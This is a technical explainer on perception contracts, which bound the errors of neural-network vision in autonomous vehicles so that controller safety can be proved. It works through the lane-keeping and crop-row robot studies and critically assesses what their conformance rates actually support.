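# What perception contracts for vision-based control systems certify

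## How a bound on vision errors enters a safety proof

A perception contract is a limit on the errors of a learned vision system, chosen so that a vehicle steered using that system stays safe as long as the errors stay within the limit. The vehicle can be a car holding its lane, a farm robot driving between rows of maize, an aircraft approaching a runway or a drone flying through gates. In all of these, a neural network reduces each camera image to a few numbers, such as the distance from the lane centre and the heading, and an ordinary control program uses those numbers to steer. Control engineers have good methods for proving such a program safe when they know how large the errors in its inputs can be, but they usually don't know this for a neural network. A perception contract supplies that bound for the proof, and someone then has to check whether the network's errors stay within it.

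Much of the work comes from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022) built such bounds, which they called "approximate abstractions", in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) developed the theory under the name "perception contracts" in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*.

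### The loop and its unspecified part

A vision-based control system runs in a loop. At time t the vehicle is in some state x(t), its true physical condition: position, heading, speed. A camera takes an image, which depends on the state and also on environment parameters e, such as lighting, fog or the type of road. The perception pipeline, meaning everything from the camera to the final numbers, turns the image into an estimate of the state, or of those parts of it that matter for steering. Write h(x, e) for that estimate. The controller g turns the estimate into a command, such as a steering angle, and the vehicle's dynamics f turn the present state and the command into the next state:

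x(t+1) = f( x(t), g( h( x(t), e ) ) )

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write the loop in terms of three functions, f, g and h. The dynamics f are familiar equations of motion, and the controller g is an ordinary program. For lane keeping, Hsieh and colleagues use a three-equation model of a car and a steering rule a few lines long. The third function, h, includes a large neural network and the physics of light falling on a road. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, treat their h as a black box that they can run but not analyse.

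The size of h is one obstacle to verifying it. Another is that proving a component does its job requires a statement of what the job is, and no such statement exists for vision. It would have to list, for each state, the images that a camera might record there. Astorga and colleagues regard that as impossible to write down formally. A car 40 centimetres left of centre produces one image at noon on dry asphalt, another at dusk in the rain, and another where the paint has worn off. Enumerating every possible image is also impractical. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, count 256 to the power 1.8 million possible colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels, a number with more than four million digits. Nearly all of these images are noise that no road will ever produce.

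Tools for verifying neural networks mostly prove that small changes to the pixels of a given image leave the output roughly unchanged. A network with this property can still consistently place the car in the wrong lane. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to try to prove anything mathematically about the step from state to image.

A lane may be hard to define in pixels, but the requirement on the whole vehicle is easy to state as an inequality between physical quantities, such as "the car's offset from the centre stays below half the lane width". Perception contracts start from this requirement and work backwards to a requirement on the vision system's estimates. These estimates are also physical quantities, so nobody has to define anything in terms of pixels.

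### Conformance and correctness

Formally, a perception contract M is a rule that assigns to every true state x a set M(x) of allowed estimates. For a car 30 centimetres left of centre, M(x) might contain every estimate between 10 and 50 centimetres left. Now let R be a set of states, all of them safe, that the vehicle is supposed never to leave. In the version that Miao and colleagues use, M has to meet two conditions:

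- **Conformance:** h(x, e) lies in M(x), for every state x in R and every environment e in scope.
- **Correctness:** f(x, g(z)) lies in R, for every state x in R and every estimate z in M(x).

The second condition, correctness, concerns a substitute system without the camera and the network. At each step, the controller in this system may receive any estimate in M(x), including the most damaging one. The condition involves f, g and M but not h. Engineers have f, g and M written down, which is why a solver or program-analysis tool can settle correctness even though it cannot settle conformance.

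The two conditions together make the real system safe, by induction on time. The real vehicle starts in R. Suppose it is in R at time t. By conformance, the real pipeline's estimate, h(x(t), e), belongs to M(x(t)). By correctness, acting on any member of M(x(t)) takes the vehicle to a state in R, so x(t+1) is in R. The vehicle therefore stays in R at every step, and since R contains only safe states, it is safe throughout. A set like R, which the system never leaves once inside, is called an *invariant*.

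The proof is almost trivial, but it is useful because it shows exactly which assumptions are needed. Conformance must hold at every step, because after a single estimate outside M(x) the proof guarantees nothing about any later time. Conformance is needed only on R, so a lane-keeping network can give useless estimates for a state outside R, such as a car parked sideways on the verge, without affecting the proof. The environment e doesn't have to stay constant. Hsieh and colleagues model it as constant through a run (one complete drive), but if conformance holds for every e in scope, the light can change at each step and the same induction still works.

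The proof requires the estimate to depend only on the current state and environment. But the drone in the study by Li and colleagues locates itself with a filter that also uses earlier images. For a pipeline like this, conformance has to hold whatever the filter has stored up to that moment.

Conformance and correctness are each easy to satisfy alone. If M(x) contains every conceivable estimate, every network conforms, but the substitute system will almost certainly crash. Correctness holds for any decent controller if M(x) contains only the true value, but no real network conforms to that contract. If M(x) is empty, correctness at x holds vacuously because there is no estimate that could cause a failure. Hsieh and colleagues obtained empty sets for some regions of the lane-keeping problem and scored the network's conformance there as zero. The existence of a provably correct contract therefore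 gives no information about a given network. M must be wide enough to include the network's actual estimates and narrow enough for the controller to handle them, and no such M exists if the network is poor or the controller is too sensitive to errors.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Splitting a proof in this way is called assume-guarantee reasoning, and it is much older than learned vision. *Compositional Verification in Linear-Time Temporal Logic* (2000) traces it to work by Misra and Chandy, Jones, and Lamport in the early 1980s. A module of a program behaves properly only if its surroundings do, so computer scientists state what each module assumes about the rest of the system and what it guarantees in return, then prove the modules one at a time.

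The simplest rule involves two components, an assumption A, and a property P. If the first component ensures P whenever A holds, and the second ensures A, then together they ensure P. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) apply the rule to an aircraft that taxis by camera. The first component is the controller and the aircraft's dynamics, the second is the camera and the network, and A is a condition on the estimates that the network passes to the controller. Proving P under A corresponds to correctness, and showing that the camera and network satisfy A corresponds to conformance. They call a formal check of conformance infeasible because the network is complex and there is no mathematical model of the camera and the random conditions around it.

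The proof avoids circular reasoning by using induction over time. The controller keeps the car near the lane centre only if the estimates are good, and the estimates are good only if the car is near the lane centre, where the camera has a clear view of both lines. But the estimate at time t depends on where the car is at t, and where the car is at t+1 depends on that estimate. Each claim therefore depends only on earlier ones, and the induction begins at the starting state.

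Li and colleagues discuss a related worry about their own version of the theorem, which requires conformance on a set containing every state the real system can reach. This seems to require knowing where the aircraft can go before proving it. They answer that the first set can be very crude, such as a generous box around the approach path, and the contract then yields a much tighter one. Conformance on the states that the *substitute* system can reach is in fact enough for the induction, because the real system cannot reach any other state as long as it conforms.

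One can derive the assumption A from the controller alone. For a given f, g and requirement, there is a largest set of estimates that does no harm. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues call this set the weakest assumption and compute it automatically, without looking at any network. *Safe AI* (2022) proposes the same approach in the vocabulary of program proofs. It suggests computing the controller's weakest precondition, the least that must be true of its input for the system to stay safe, and using that as the specification of the vision component. Astorga and colleagues point out that for realistic vehicles the largest set may be too intricate to express in any manageable logic. They instead look for a simpler contract inside it that still covers the errors the network makes on a collection of images. This contract excludes some harmless estimates, so a violation does not by itself mean danger.

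### A car with one dimension

Most of this is visible in a car reduced to a single number, its offset y from the lane centre. Let the lane be the range from −1 to 1. At each step the controller reads the estimate ŷ and moves the car back by half of it:

y(t+1) = y(t) − 0.5 ŷ(t)

With perfect vision the offset halves at every step. Suppose now that ŷ is wrong by at most r. The new offset is then half the old one plus or minus at most half the error, so its size is at most 0.5|y| + 0.5r. To stay in the lane the car needs 0.5|y| + 0.5r ≤ 1, which gives

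r ≤ 2 − |y|

The tolerance is 2 at the centre of the lane and shrinks to 1 at the edge. Astorga and colleagues describe the same pattern in real lane keeping, where a car in mid-lane and pointing straight ahead can tolerate more error than one near the line. This is why a contract makes the allowed set depend on the state. A single bound for the whole lane would have to be the strictest one, r = 1, and a network with an error of 1.5 in mid-lane would fail it even though that error is within the tolerance there.

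Suppose that the engineer picks a different invariant. Proofs in control theory often show that the error never grows, and a designer might well ask for that here: the next offset must be no larger than the present one. (This compares two successive states, but one can store the previous offset as part of the state and treat the demand as an ordinary invariant.) The condition becomes 0.5|y| + 0.5r ≤ |y|, or

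r ≤ |y|

This again allows an error of 1 at the edge, but it allows no error at the centre. If a car is exactly on the centre line and its estimate is wrong by a millimetre, it will move half a millimetre off the line, which is more than the condition allows there.

| True offset y | Estimates that keep the car in the lane | Tolerated error r | Estimates that keep the offset from growing | Tolerated error r |
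|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 to 2 | 2 | 0 only | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1 to 3 | 1.5 | 0 to 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 to 4 | 1 | 0 to 4 | 1 |

The same controller and network can therefore score very well or very badly in mid-lane, depending on the invariant chosen for the proof. Hsieh and colleagues used a non-growing error as their invariant for lane keeping and found the lowest agreement between network and contract around the centre of the lane, which is about the safest place for a car to be. A low score there reflects the proof more than the danger. Astorga and colleagues recommend relaxing the invariant so that the offset has to shrink only when the car is some way from the centre. In the one-dimensional car, suppose that the offset must not grow while |y| is above 0.2, and that below 0.2 it need only stay below 0.2. An error of up to 0.2 is then acceptable everywhere. A network might meet that requirement,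 but the proof no longer shows anything about what the car does inside the central strip, except that it stays there.

A symmetric error bound rules out some of the harmless estimates in the table. At the right-hand edge, where y = 1, the harmless estimates run from 0 to 4. The network can overstate the offset by 3 but understate it by only 1, because overstating it only makes the car turn back harder. A contract of the form "error at most r" has to use the smaller figure in both directions. An estimate of 3 at the edge would violate that contract, even though it would bring the car to −0.5, well inside the lane.

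Besides finding an invariant, the other way to establish correctness is to compute the system's reachable set, which is all the states it can get to from its starting states. If r = 0.3 and the car can start anywhere in the lane, its offset is at most 0.65 after one step, 0.475 after two and about 0.39 after three, and the bound settles towards 0.3. These bounds are more informative than knowing only that the car stays between −1 and 1. They also suit requirements that tighten over time, such as keeping an aircraft inside an ever smaller box as it nears the runway. No program can compute the reachable set exactly for a realistic aircraft, so programs compute a larger set that is sure to contain it, called an over-approximation. If this larger set stays inside the requirement, the system with the contract in place of the vision pipeline is safe. If it does not, the analysis is inconclusive,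 because the aircraft may never reach the states that violate the requirement.

### Proof, samples and assumptions

A paper's claim that a contract makes a vision-based vehicle safe from end to end has three parts, which differ greatly in strength.

The proof covers the substitute system and uses no images. For a given f, g and M, it establishes correctness as firmly as any theorem. Hsieh and colleagues even verified the controller's actual C code, with the contract in place of the vision pipeline.

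Conformance must hold for every state and every environment, but most studies test it on a finite number of images. A simulator renders images from known states, the real pipeline processes them, and the researchers count how many estimates land in the allowed set. The resulting conformance rate depends on the distribution from which they sampled the states and conditions. The inductive proof needs the bound to hold at every step, so conformance on 95 per cent of sampled images is not enough. Hsieh and colleagues themselves warn against reading the rate as a probability that the system is safe. Other research groups replace the count with a statistical guarantee from held-out data, or derive the bound from premises about how a camera forms images. A bound derived this way depends on those premises rather than on sampling.

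The theorem of Astorga and colleagues assumes that the mathematical model can reproduce every move of the real vehicle and its surroundings, which is easy to overlook. If a crosswind shifts the one-dimensional car by up to 0.1 at each step, the tolerance falls from 2 − |y| to 1.8 − |y|. A contract proved on the windless model, with r = 1 at the edge, then lets the car reach 1.1, which is outside its lane. The network conforms to the contract and the proof is correct, but f is wrong because it omits the wind. A modeller can include the wind in f beforehand, but this makes the contract stricter.

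The choice of environment parameters is also an assumption. Miao and colleagues say they rely on domain experts to name the factors that matter, so the tests omit any factor the experts miss. A list that is adequate in one place may also be inadequate in another. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) see a fundamental gap between verifying a system under assumptions and knowing that those assumptions hold where people deploy it. They say no one had examined earlier contract methods under visual conditions that differed from those used to build their models.

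Perception contracts at least make the assumption about vision explicit. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of the assumptions behind guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems, found that safety guarantees state assumptions about perception less often than one would expect, given how much unsafe behaviour starts with a perception error. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) adds that a guarantee about one component is meaningful only if its assumptions about the environment hold, and that a claim about the whole system must include the assumptions of any statistical guarantee it uses. If a contract was checked on simulated roads by day and at dawn, a safety claim about the car that relies on it must state those conditions.

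## Lane keeping: error limits computed from the controller and checked on simulated images

Hsieh and colleagues applied this reasoning to a small electric car that keeps its lane by camera. From the steering program and a model of the car, they computed how large the vision errors could be before the car's lane tracking got worse. They then ran the vision system on simulated images and counted how often its errors stayed within that limit. Their network takes colour images of 512 by 256 pixels, whereas the largest image input they knew of in earlier verification work was 16 by 16 pixels in black and white.

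### The car, the camera and the steering rule

The car is a Polaris GEM e2, which the study ran only in Gazebo, a robotics simulator. The model is based on measurements of the vehicle, according to the documentation of the University of Illinois' *Polaris GEM e2 Simulator*. The car drives at a constant 2.8 metres per second, about 10 kilometres an hour, on a straight road with a lane 4 metres wide. It starts at most 1.2 metres from the centre line, with its heading within 15 degrees of the lane's direction. It counts as safe while the centre of its front axle is within 2 metres of the centre line, so a wheel may cross the edge of the lane while the car still counts as safe.

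The vision system uses LaneNet, a neural network introduced in *Towards End-to-End Lane Detection* (2018). One branch of LaneNet marks which pixels belong to a lane. Another gives each of those pixels a list of numbers that is similar only for pixels in the same lane, so that a clustering step can separate the lanes. Ordinary code then fits a curve to each lane, converts the curves to a view from above, and computes the estimate (d, ψ), where d is the car's distance from the lane centre and ψ is the angle between its heading and the lane.

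The steering program is the Stanley controller, a standard rule for following a path:

δ = ψ + arctan(0.45 d / 2.8)

The steering angle δ has a limit of 0.61 radians, or 35 degrees, either way. The first term lines the wheels up with the lane, and the second turns them towards the centre by an angle that grows with the offset. Every tenth of a second the model updates the car's true offset y and heading θ:

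y(t+1) = y(t) + 0.28 sin(θ(t) + δ)

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + 0.16 sin δ

The car covers 0.28 metres in one step, and 0.16 is that distance divided by the 1.75 metres between its axles. (A third equation gives the position along the road, which doesn't matter on a straight lane.) The correct estimates are d = −y and ψ = −θ, and with them the offset shrinks by about 4.5 per cent at each step.

### From the requirement to an allowed radius

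To prove that the car stays in its lane, Hsieh and colleagues defined a tracking error V as the square root of d² + ψ², using the true values of d in metres and ψ in radians. V is at most 1.23 at the permitted starting states. If V never grows, the offset cannot exceed 1.23 metres, well within the 2-metre limit. The contract therefore has to exclude every estimate that would make V grow in the next step.

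They divided the range of starting offsets and headings into a grid and built one allowed set for each cell. One such cell covers offsets from 0.9 to 1.2 metres and headings from 12 to 15 degrees, so the car is far from the centre and pointing further outwards. The method has three steps:

1. **Fit the centre.** The vision system processes images from the cell, and linear regression fits its estimates as a function of the true values z\*. The fitted value, A z\* + b, becomes the centre of the allowed set. If LaneNet overstates the offset by 10 centimetres throughout the cell, the centre moves by 10 centimetres too.
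2. **Find the nearest harmful estimate.** An optimisation program, Gurobi, searches all states in the cell and all possible estimates for the case in which V grows and the estimate lies closest to the centre.
3. **Set the radius.** The distance found in the second step, less the solver's own margin of error, becomes the radius r of the allowed set.

In symbols, the second step is

minimise ‖z − (A z\*(x) + b)‖ over states x in the cell and estimates z, subject to x′ = f(x, g(z)) and V(x′) > V(x)

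The radius is infinite if no estimate can make V grow, and the allowed set is empty if the fitted centre itself makes V grow. The computation took less than ten seconds per cell on average, and about 23 minutes for the slowest grid.

This calculation uses LaneNet's observed errors only to set the centre. It does not use their scatter around the regression line, so if a change in the light doubled the scatter without changing the average error, the solver would return the same radius, but fewer estimates would fall inside it. Only the later count of images can show whether LaneNet is good enough.

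One can compute the radius for the example cell from the published constants, assuming that LaneNet has no bias there. In the cell's most demanding state, the vehicle is 0.9 metres off centre and heading 12 degrees outwards. The controller should then steer 20 degrees back towards the centre, and V starts to grow if it steers less than about 11 degrees. An error of 0.17 radians (between 9 and 10 degrees) in the estimated heading is enough to cause that, while an error in the estimated offset alone would have to exceed a metre.

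But the allowed set is a circle with the same radius for metres and radians, about 0.16 here. The contract therefore excludes a harmless estimate that is wrong by 20 centimetres in offset but correct in heading. Hsieh and colleagues note that their method also works with other norms and with rescaled coordinates, which would allow a better-fitting shape. With the circle, part of any shortfall in LaneNet's score may come from errors that the controller could easily handle.

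### Checking the C code

The optimiser works on formulas, but a car runs code, and the two can differ. For example, a C programmer would normally compute the arctangent of a quotient with the function atan2, which handles a zero denominator. To address this difference, the authors used CBMC, which *The C Bounded Model Checker* (Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig, 2023) describes as a tool that either finds a violated assertion in a C program or proves the assertions safe up to a given bound, typically on the number of times each loop repeats.

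Hsieh and colleagues replaced the camera and LaneNet with a short C function. Its precondition is that the car's state lies in one of the cells, and its postcondition is that the pair of numbers it returns lies in that cell's allowed set. The pair is otherwise arbitrary. They combined this function with the C code for the controller and the car model, and CBMC verified the invariant for the contracts they had computed. Their example code performs a single step and has no loops, so CBMC's bound does not limit the check. Induction then extends the result to any number of steps.

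### Counting estimates on simulated images

To measure conformance, the researchers needed images from known states. They placed the simulated car at each state rather than driving it there, according to their University of Illinois data repository, *Approximated Abstract Perception Experiments*. They drew states uniformly within each cell, and environments uniformly from three types of road (two, four and six lanes) and two lighting conditions (day and dawn). Each cell received at least 300 images, for a total of at least 48,000 on the finest grid. The researchers say one could collect the same data with a real car at a higher cost, using an accurate sensor such as GPS for the true state.

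They computed a conformance rate for each cell, which they call its empirical precision. A sample of 300 can flatter the network by chance, so they added a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to lie from its true value. Let p̂ be the measured rate on N independent images and p the rate that an unlimited number of images from the same distribution would give. Then, with probability at least 1 − α,

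p ≥ p̂ − √( ln(1/α) / 2N )

For N = 300 and α = 0.1, the margin is 0.062. A cell that scores 91 per cent therefore has a true rate of at least 84.8 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence, and a cell must score above 96.2 per cent for its lower bound to exceed 90 per cent. A perfect score gives a bound of only 93.8 per cent. The inequality is cautious in that case, since an exact binomial calculation would give 99.2 per cent, but no finite sample can bring the bound to 100. The 90 per cent confidence applies to each cell separately, and confidence that the bounds hold for all 160 cells together is lower.

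The inequality holds for any distribution, provided that the images are drawn independently from it and were not used to fit the contract. The result applies only to the distribution sampled. Uniform sampling gives a car pointing 15 degrees out of its lane the same weight as a car driving straight down the middle, and gives rain and darkness no weight.

An average over six combinations of road and lighting can also hide poor performance on one of them. If LaneNet failed on 60 per cent of the images from one combination and on none of the others, a cell would still score 90 per cent. Road and lighting stay constant through a run in this study's model, so a car in the bad combination would stay in it for the whole run.

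### Good cells, bad cells and the choice of invariant

Hsieh and colleagues tried grids of 40, 80 and 160 cells, with cells 0.3 metres wide that span 6, 3 and 1.5 degrees of heading respectively. Rates rose as the cells shrank, and exceeded 90 per cent in several cells of the finest grid. They give two reasons for this. A straight line fits the network's average error better over a small range, and a small cell is less likely to contain a single state that limits the radius for all the others. Rates also rose when they tested only on two-lane roads, because LaneNet's estimates varied less.

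In all these grids the rates were near zero in a patch around the lane centre, for the reason that the one-dimensional car illustrated. For a car that points straight ahead, and whose offset the vision system estimates correctly, the steering rule gives the heading error at which V starts to grow as arctan(0.45 |y| / 2.8):

| Distance from lane centre | Heading error at which V starts to grow |
|---|---|
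| 1.2 m | 10.9° |
| 0.6 m | 5.5° |
| 0.3 m | 2.8° |
| 0.1 m | 0.9° |
| 0 | any error |

The radius is therefore close to zero in the central cells, where any bias in LaneNet can make the fitted centre itself harmful and so leave the set empty.

The patch of low rates moves when the proof changes. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, mainly used a different tracking error, the size of the steering command before the limit applies. That error is zero whenever the car's heading and offset cancel out, and the low rates formed a diagonal band across the whole grid. When the tracking error was the offset alone, the low rates followed the centre line at every heading. With the V described above, the band shrank to a spot. All three choices serve to prove the same requirement about the same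 car, so a low rate in one of these places is poor evidence of danger.

The two corners of the grid where the car is far from the centre and pointing outwards also had near-zero rates, and these are harder to dismiss. With exact estimates, V at the extreme corner falls from 1.23 to 1.16 in one step, so the controller can handle the situation and the failure must come from LaneNet's estimates. The camera may not capture one of the lane lines when it points out of the lane, though the paper doesn't investigate the cause. Some of the errors there may be harmless offset errors that the circle excludes.

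The repair for the centre replaces the shrinking requirement with a barrier, which lets V rise or fall as long as it stays at or below 1.27. Hsieh's doctoral thesis, *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2023), explains the choice of 1.27. The barrier must enclose all the starting states, where V reaches 1.23, and exclude all the unsafe ones, where V exceeds 2, so any limit between those values would work.

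The low rates disappeared around the centre but remained in the two corners, where the car is already close enough to the barrier for a bad estimate to carry it across. Hsieh tested this version only on two-lane roads and computed one radius for the whole region instead of one per cell. This version also requires more work from the designer, who must first prove that V does not grow under perfect vision and find a suitable barrier. The resulting proof is weaker because it no longer shows that the car approaches the centre.

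In both versions, the proof covers states that the images do not. The region V ≤ 1.27 includes a car on the centre line with a heading of 1.27 radians, or 73 degrees, but the grid stops at 15 degrees. The shrinking requirement has a milder form of the same problem, because V can fall while the heading passes 15 degrees if the offset falls enough to compensate. A well-steered car may never pass 15 degrees this way, but conformance has to hold wherever the substitute system can go, and the study has no images from beyond the grid.

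### Fifty runs of three seconds

Hsieh and colleagues also compared the contract with LaneNet in simulated drives. They started the car 50 times at random, between 0.6 and 0.9 metres from the centre and within 3 degrees of straight ahead, and let it drive for 3 seconds, or 8.4 metres. They did this with LaneNet, with perfect estimates, and with estimates picked at random at each step from the set the contract allows. They used the coarsest contract, with 40 cells, because it was the least accurate.

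The car using LaneNet and the car using the contract both tracked the lane with a bias that the car with perfect estimates did not have, and their average tracking errors were similar. The authors take this as empirical evidence that the substitute system approximates the real one on average.

That result gives a safety argument only modest support, because the proof concerns the worst estimate in the allowed set and a random choice will seldom be the worst. Two systems can also have similar averages when one often produces estimates outside the contract. The starting states avoided the difficult corners, and 3 seconds is only long enough for the controller to remove about three quarters of the offset with perfect vision.

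### The crop-row robot

The second case study shows that the method isn't specific to one car. CropFollow is a navigation system for a small robot that drives under the leaves between two rows of crops. A different network, ResNet-18, estimates the robot's heading and its distance from the middle of the row, and a modified Stanley controller sets its rate of turn. The robot moves at 1 metre per second in a row 0.76 metres wide.

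It fails if it comes more than 0.38 metres from the middle, where it hits the plants, or if it turns more than 30 degrees from the row. The second limit exists because of the vision system: beyond 30 degrees the network becomes highly inaccurate and the robot may not recover. (The formula in the 2022 paper joins the two conditions with "and", which would make the robot unsafe only if it did both. Hsieh has "or".)

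The simulated environments were five fields, three with maize at different stages of growth and two with tobacco. The grids had 25, 100 and 400 cells and covered offsets up to 0.228 metres. The tests used the steering-command tracking error from the 2021 study, and the results had the same pattern as the car's: a diagonal band of low rates through the centre, poor results in two corners, and higher rates on finer grids. The band appeared again with a different network, vehicle and setting, which supports the explanation that the invariant causes it.

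### What a high rate supports

In their introduction, Hsieh and colleagues write that the end-to-end system is safe in the cells with rates above 90 per cent, because the contract probably covers everything the vision system does there. But at a rate of 90 per cent, one estimate in ten falls outside the contract, so the rates don't support this claim.

They are more careful where they define the rate. They write that it can be interpreted as a probability of system-level safety only if we know how the sampling distribution relates to the states and conditions that a car actually meets.

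For cells with a high rate, the study supports a claim about one step. If a state is drawn uniformly from such a cell and one of the six combinations of road and light is chosen at random, the probability that V does not grow in the next step is at least the cell's lower bound. These cells lie away from both the lane centre and the two outward-pointing corners, mostly in the finest grid.

The end-to-end argument applies from such a cell only while the car stays in similar cells and every estimate conforms. A working controller soon steers the car out of those cells and into the middle of the lane, where the shrinking requirement allows almost no error. The barrier version covers the middle, but its invariant also contains the two corners, where LaneNet's estimates almost never conform. A smaller barrier, for a car that starts nearer the centre, might exclude the corners, but the paper reports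 results only for 1.27.

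## Lane keeping and crop rows: contracts learned as logical formulas

The circles used by Hsieh and colleagues exclude some errors that the controller could easily tolerate. Astorga and colleagues instead used a program to learn the shape of the allowed set from images. The program produces a logical formula that combines inequalities between the true state and the estimate. They tested the method in simulation on the same electric car and crop-row robot, with the same networks.

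### A learner and a solver

Their program, Perceptor, starts from pairs. Each pair consists of the vehicle's true state when the simulator rendered an image and the network's estimate from that image. Call a pair harmless if a vehicle that acts on the estimate keeps the invariant for one more step, and harmful if it does not. Perceptor looks for a formula that accepts all the harmless pairs in its training data and no harmful pair at all, including those that nobody has sampled. It does this in a loop:

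1. A learner builds a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the numbers in a pair, that sorts the known pairs without a single mistake.
2. The optimisation program Gurobi searches for a pair that the tree accepts but that breaks the invariant.
3. If Gurobi finds one, the learner adds it to the harmful examples and builds a new tree. If Gurobi finds none, the tree becomes the contract.

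This is a form of counterexample-guided synthesis, an established way of generating programs. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019) had already applied it to vision-based vehicles, using counterexamples to build a simplified model of the vision system while designing a controller. Astorga and colleagues keep the controller fixed and change only the contract.

The one-dimensional car illustrates the loop. In the region from y = 0.5 to y = 1, suppose the only requirement is that the car stay in its lane. Suppose also that the network's errors on the training images, ŷ − y, lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and that the learner puts each threshold halfway between the nearest harmless and harmful examples.

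| Round | Errors that the proposed contract accepts | Counterexample | Next offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | y = 1, ŷ = −1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | above −1.05 | y = 1, ŷ = −0.04 | 1.02 |
| 3 | above −0.57 | y = 0.5, ŷ = 4.5 | −1.75 |
| 4 | −0.57 to 2.05 | none | |

The errors that are harmless everywhere in this region run from −1 to 2.5. The learned contract fits inside that range and allows larger errors on the side where they do less damage, which a symmetric bound cannot do. It also accepts errors 20 times as large as any in the training data, because its thresholds depend on where the solver's counterexamples fall. A contract of this kind therefore isn't an estimate of how large the network's errors are.

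### A contract for one region of the lane

Astorga and colleagues print one of the contracts for the car. It covers states between 0.6 and 1.2 metres to the left of the lane centre, with the car pointing about 6 to 9 degrees back towards the centre. Here y and θ are the true offset and heading, and d and ψ are the estimates:

if y + θ + d + ψ ≥ 0.163

then y + θ − ψ ≥ 0.859 and y + θ + d + ψ < 0.415

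else θ + ψ < 0.132

The estimates have the opposite sign to the true values, so d + y is the error in the offset, in metres, and ψ + θ is the error in the heading, in radians. The formula adds the two errors together and treats the total in three ways:

- Below 0.163, it accepts the estimate as long as the heading error is below 0.132 radians, or 7.6 degrees.
- From 0.163 up to 0.415, it accepts the estimate only if y + θ − ψ is at least 0.859, a condition that is easier to meet when the car is far from the centre.
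- At 0.415 or more, it rejects the estimate.

All these limits are on positive errors. A positive heading error means the network overestimates how sharply the car is turned towards the centre, so the controller steers back outwards. If the offset estimate is exact, the formula rejects a 10-degree error of this kind everywhere in the region. It accepts a negative heading error of any size. Such an error makes the car turn harder towards the centre, but the steering angle cannot exceed 35 degrees, so even the hardest turn reduces the tracking error V in the next step.

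Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such a contract by hand, since nobody can predict what errors a network trained on large amounts of data will make in each region. They consider the learned formulas readable, and this one is, although its thresholds have no obvious physical meaning.

### Safe and unsafe regions

The training data for the car consisted of 24,144 pairs, with states, roads and lighting drawn uniformly from the same ranges as in the earlier study. The researchers divided the states into 40 regions of about 600 pairs each and ran the loop separately for each region. For the crop-row robot, they had 7,733 pairs in 25 regions.

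A region counts as safe if all its training pairs are harmless. Under the strict invariant, which forbids V to grow, 22 of the lane regions were safe and 18 were unsafe. Some of the unsafe regions lay around the lane centre, as in the earlier study. Under the relaxed invariant, which lets V grow as long as it stays at or below 1, 30 regions were safe and 10 were unsafe.

In an unsafe region, the contract must accept the harmless training pairs and reject the others. The researchers tried two sets of inequalities. One used only the two errors, and the other used all four numbers, which let the tolerance vary with the car's position inside a region.

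| Invariant | Speed (m/s) | Inequalities use | Contracts found, safe regions | Contracts found, unsafe regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2.8 | errors only | 18 of 22 | 13 of 18 |
| Strict | 2.8 | all four numbers | 19 of 22 | 12 of 18 |
| Relaxed | 2.8 | errors only | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Relaxed | 2.8 | all four numbers | 26 of 30 | 7 of 10 |
| Relaxed | 2.5 to 3.0 | errors only | 28 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
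| Relaxed | 2.5 to 3.0 | all four numbers | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 |

The paper's text and table conflict on one of these results. According to the text, the four-number version found contracts in all 30 safe regions at both constant and varying speed, but the table gives 26 at constant speed. The table is probably right, because a later comparison in the paper gives a total of 33 of 40 regions, which matches 26 plus 7.

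The four missing contracts must exist, however, and Perceptor's search failed to find them. For all 30 safe regions, Perceptor found contracts that are correct at every speed from 2.5 to 3.0 metres per second, so they are also correct at the constant speed of 2.8.

Varying the speed makes a contract stricter, because an estimate has to preserve the invariant at every speed in the range. In one example, the car is in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road and heading towards the middle lane. LaneNet detects only two lanes, so the estimate places the car in the left one, and the car doesn't steer back. This estimate preserves the invariant at low speed but not at higher speeds, so the contract excludes it.

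Astorga and colleagues describe the relaxed invariant as tolerating growth in V only close to the lane centre, but V is 1 for a car that points straight ahead a metre from the centre, halfway to the limit of the lane. In each 0.05-second step of their model, the car moves at most 15 centimetres and turns less than 3 degrees. In the 20 regions within 0.6 metres of the centre, V is at most 0.65, and no steering command can raise it above about 0.81 in one step, so any estimate is harmless there, however wrong. These 20 of the 30 safe regions therefore provide no evidence about LaneNet.

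The crop-row results have the same feature. With the four-number inequalities, Perceptor found contracts for all 14 safe regions and all 11 unsafe ones. The safe regions took an average of 3.21 rounds and a maximum of 32, which is possible only if 13 of the 14 took a single round. In the first round of a safe region, the learner has received no harmful pair and can only produce a contract that accepts everything, so those 13 contracts exclude nothing.

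A car with useless vision would still be unsafe near the lane centre, because repeated bad estimates could turn it well past 15 degrees within a second. Like the barrier in the earlier study, the relaxed invariant permits headings beyond the sampled range, here up to 57 degrees. The study has no contracts or training images for those headings.

### Testing the contracts on simulated runs

To test the contracts on new images, Astorga and colleagues recorded runs with the networks steering. They recorded 800 runs of the car, each lasting 20 seconds and producing at least 400 pairs, and 400 runs of the robot, each lasting 10 seconds and producing more than 200 pairs. For every pair, they checked whether the contract accepted it and whether it was in fact harmless. They call the share of pairs on which the two results agree "precision".

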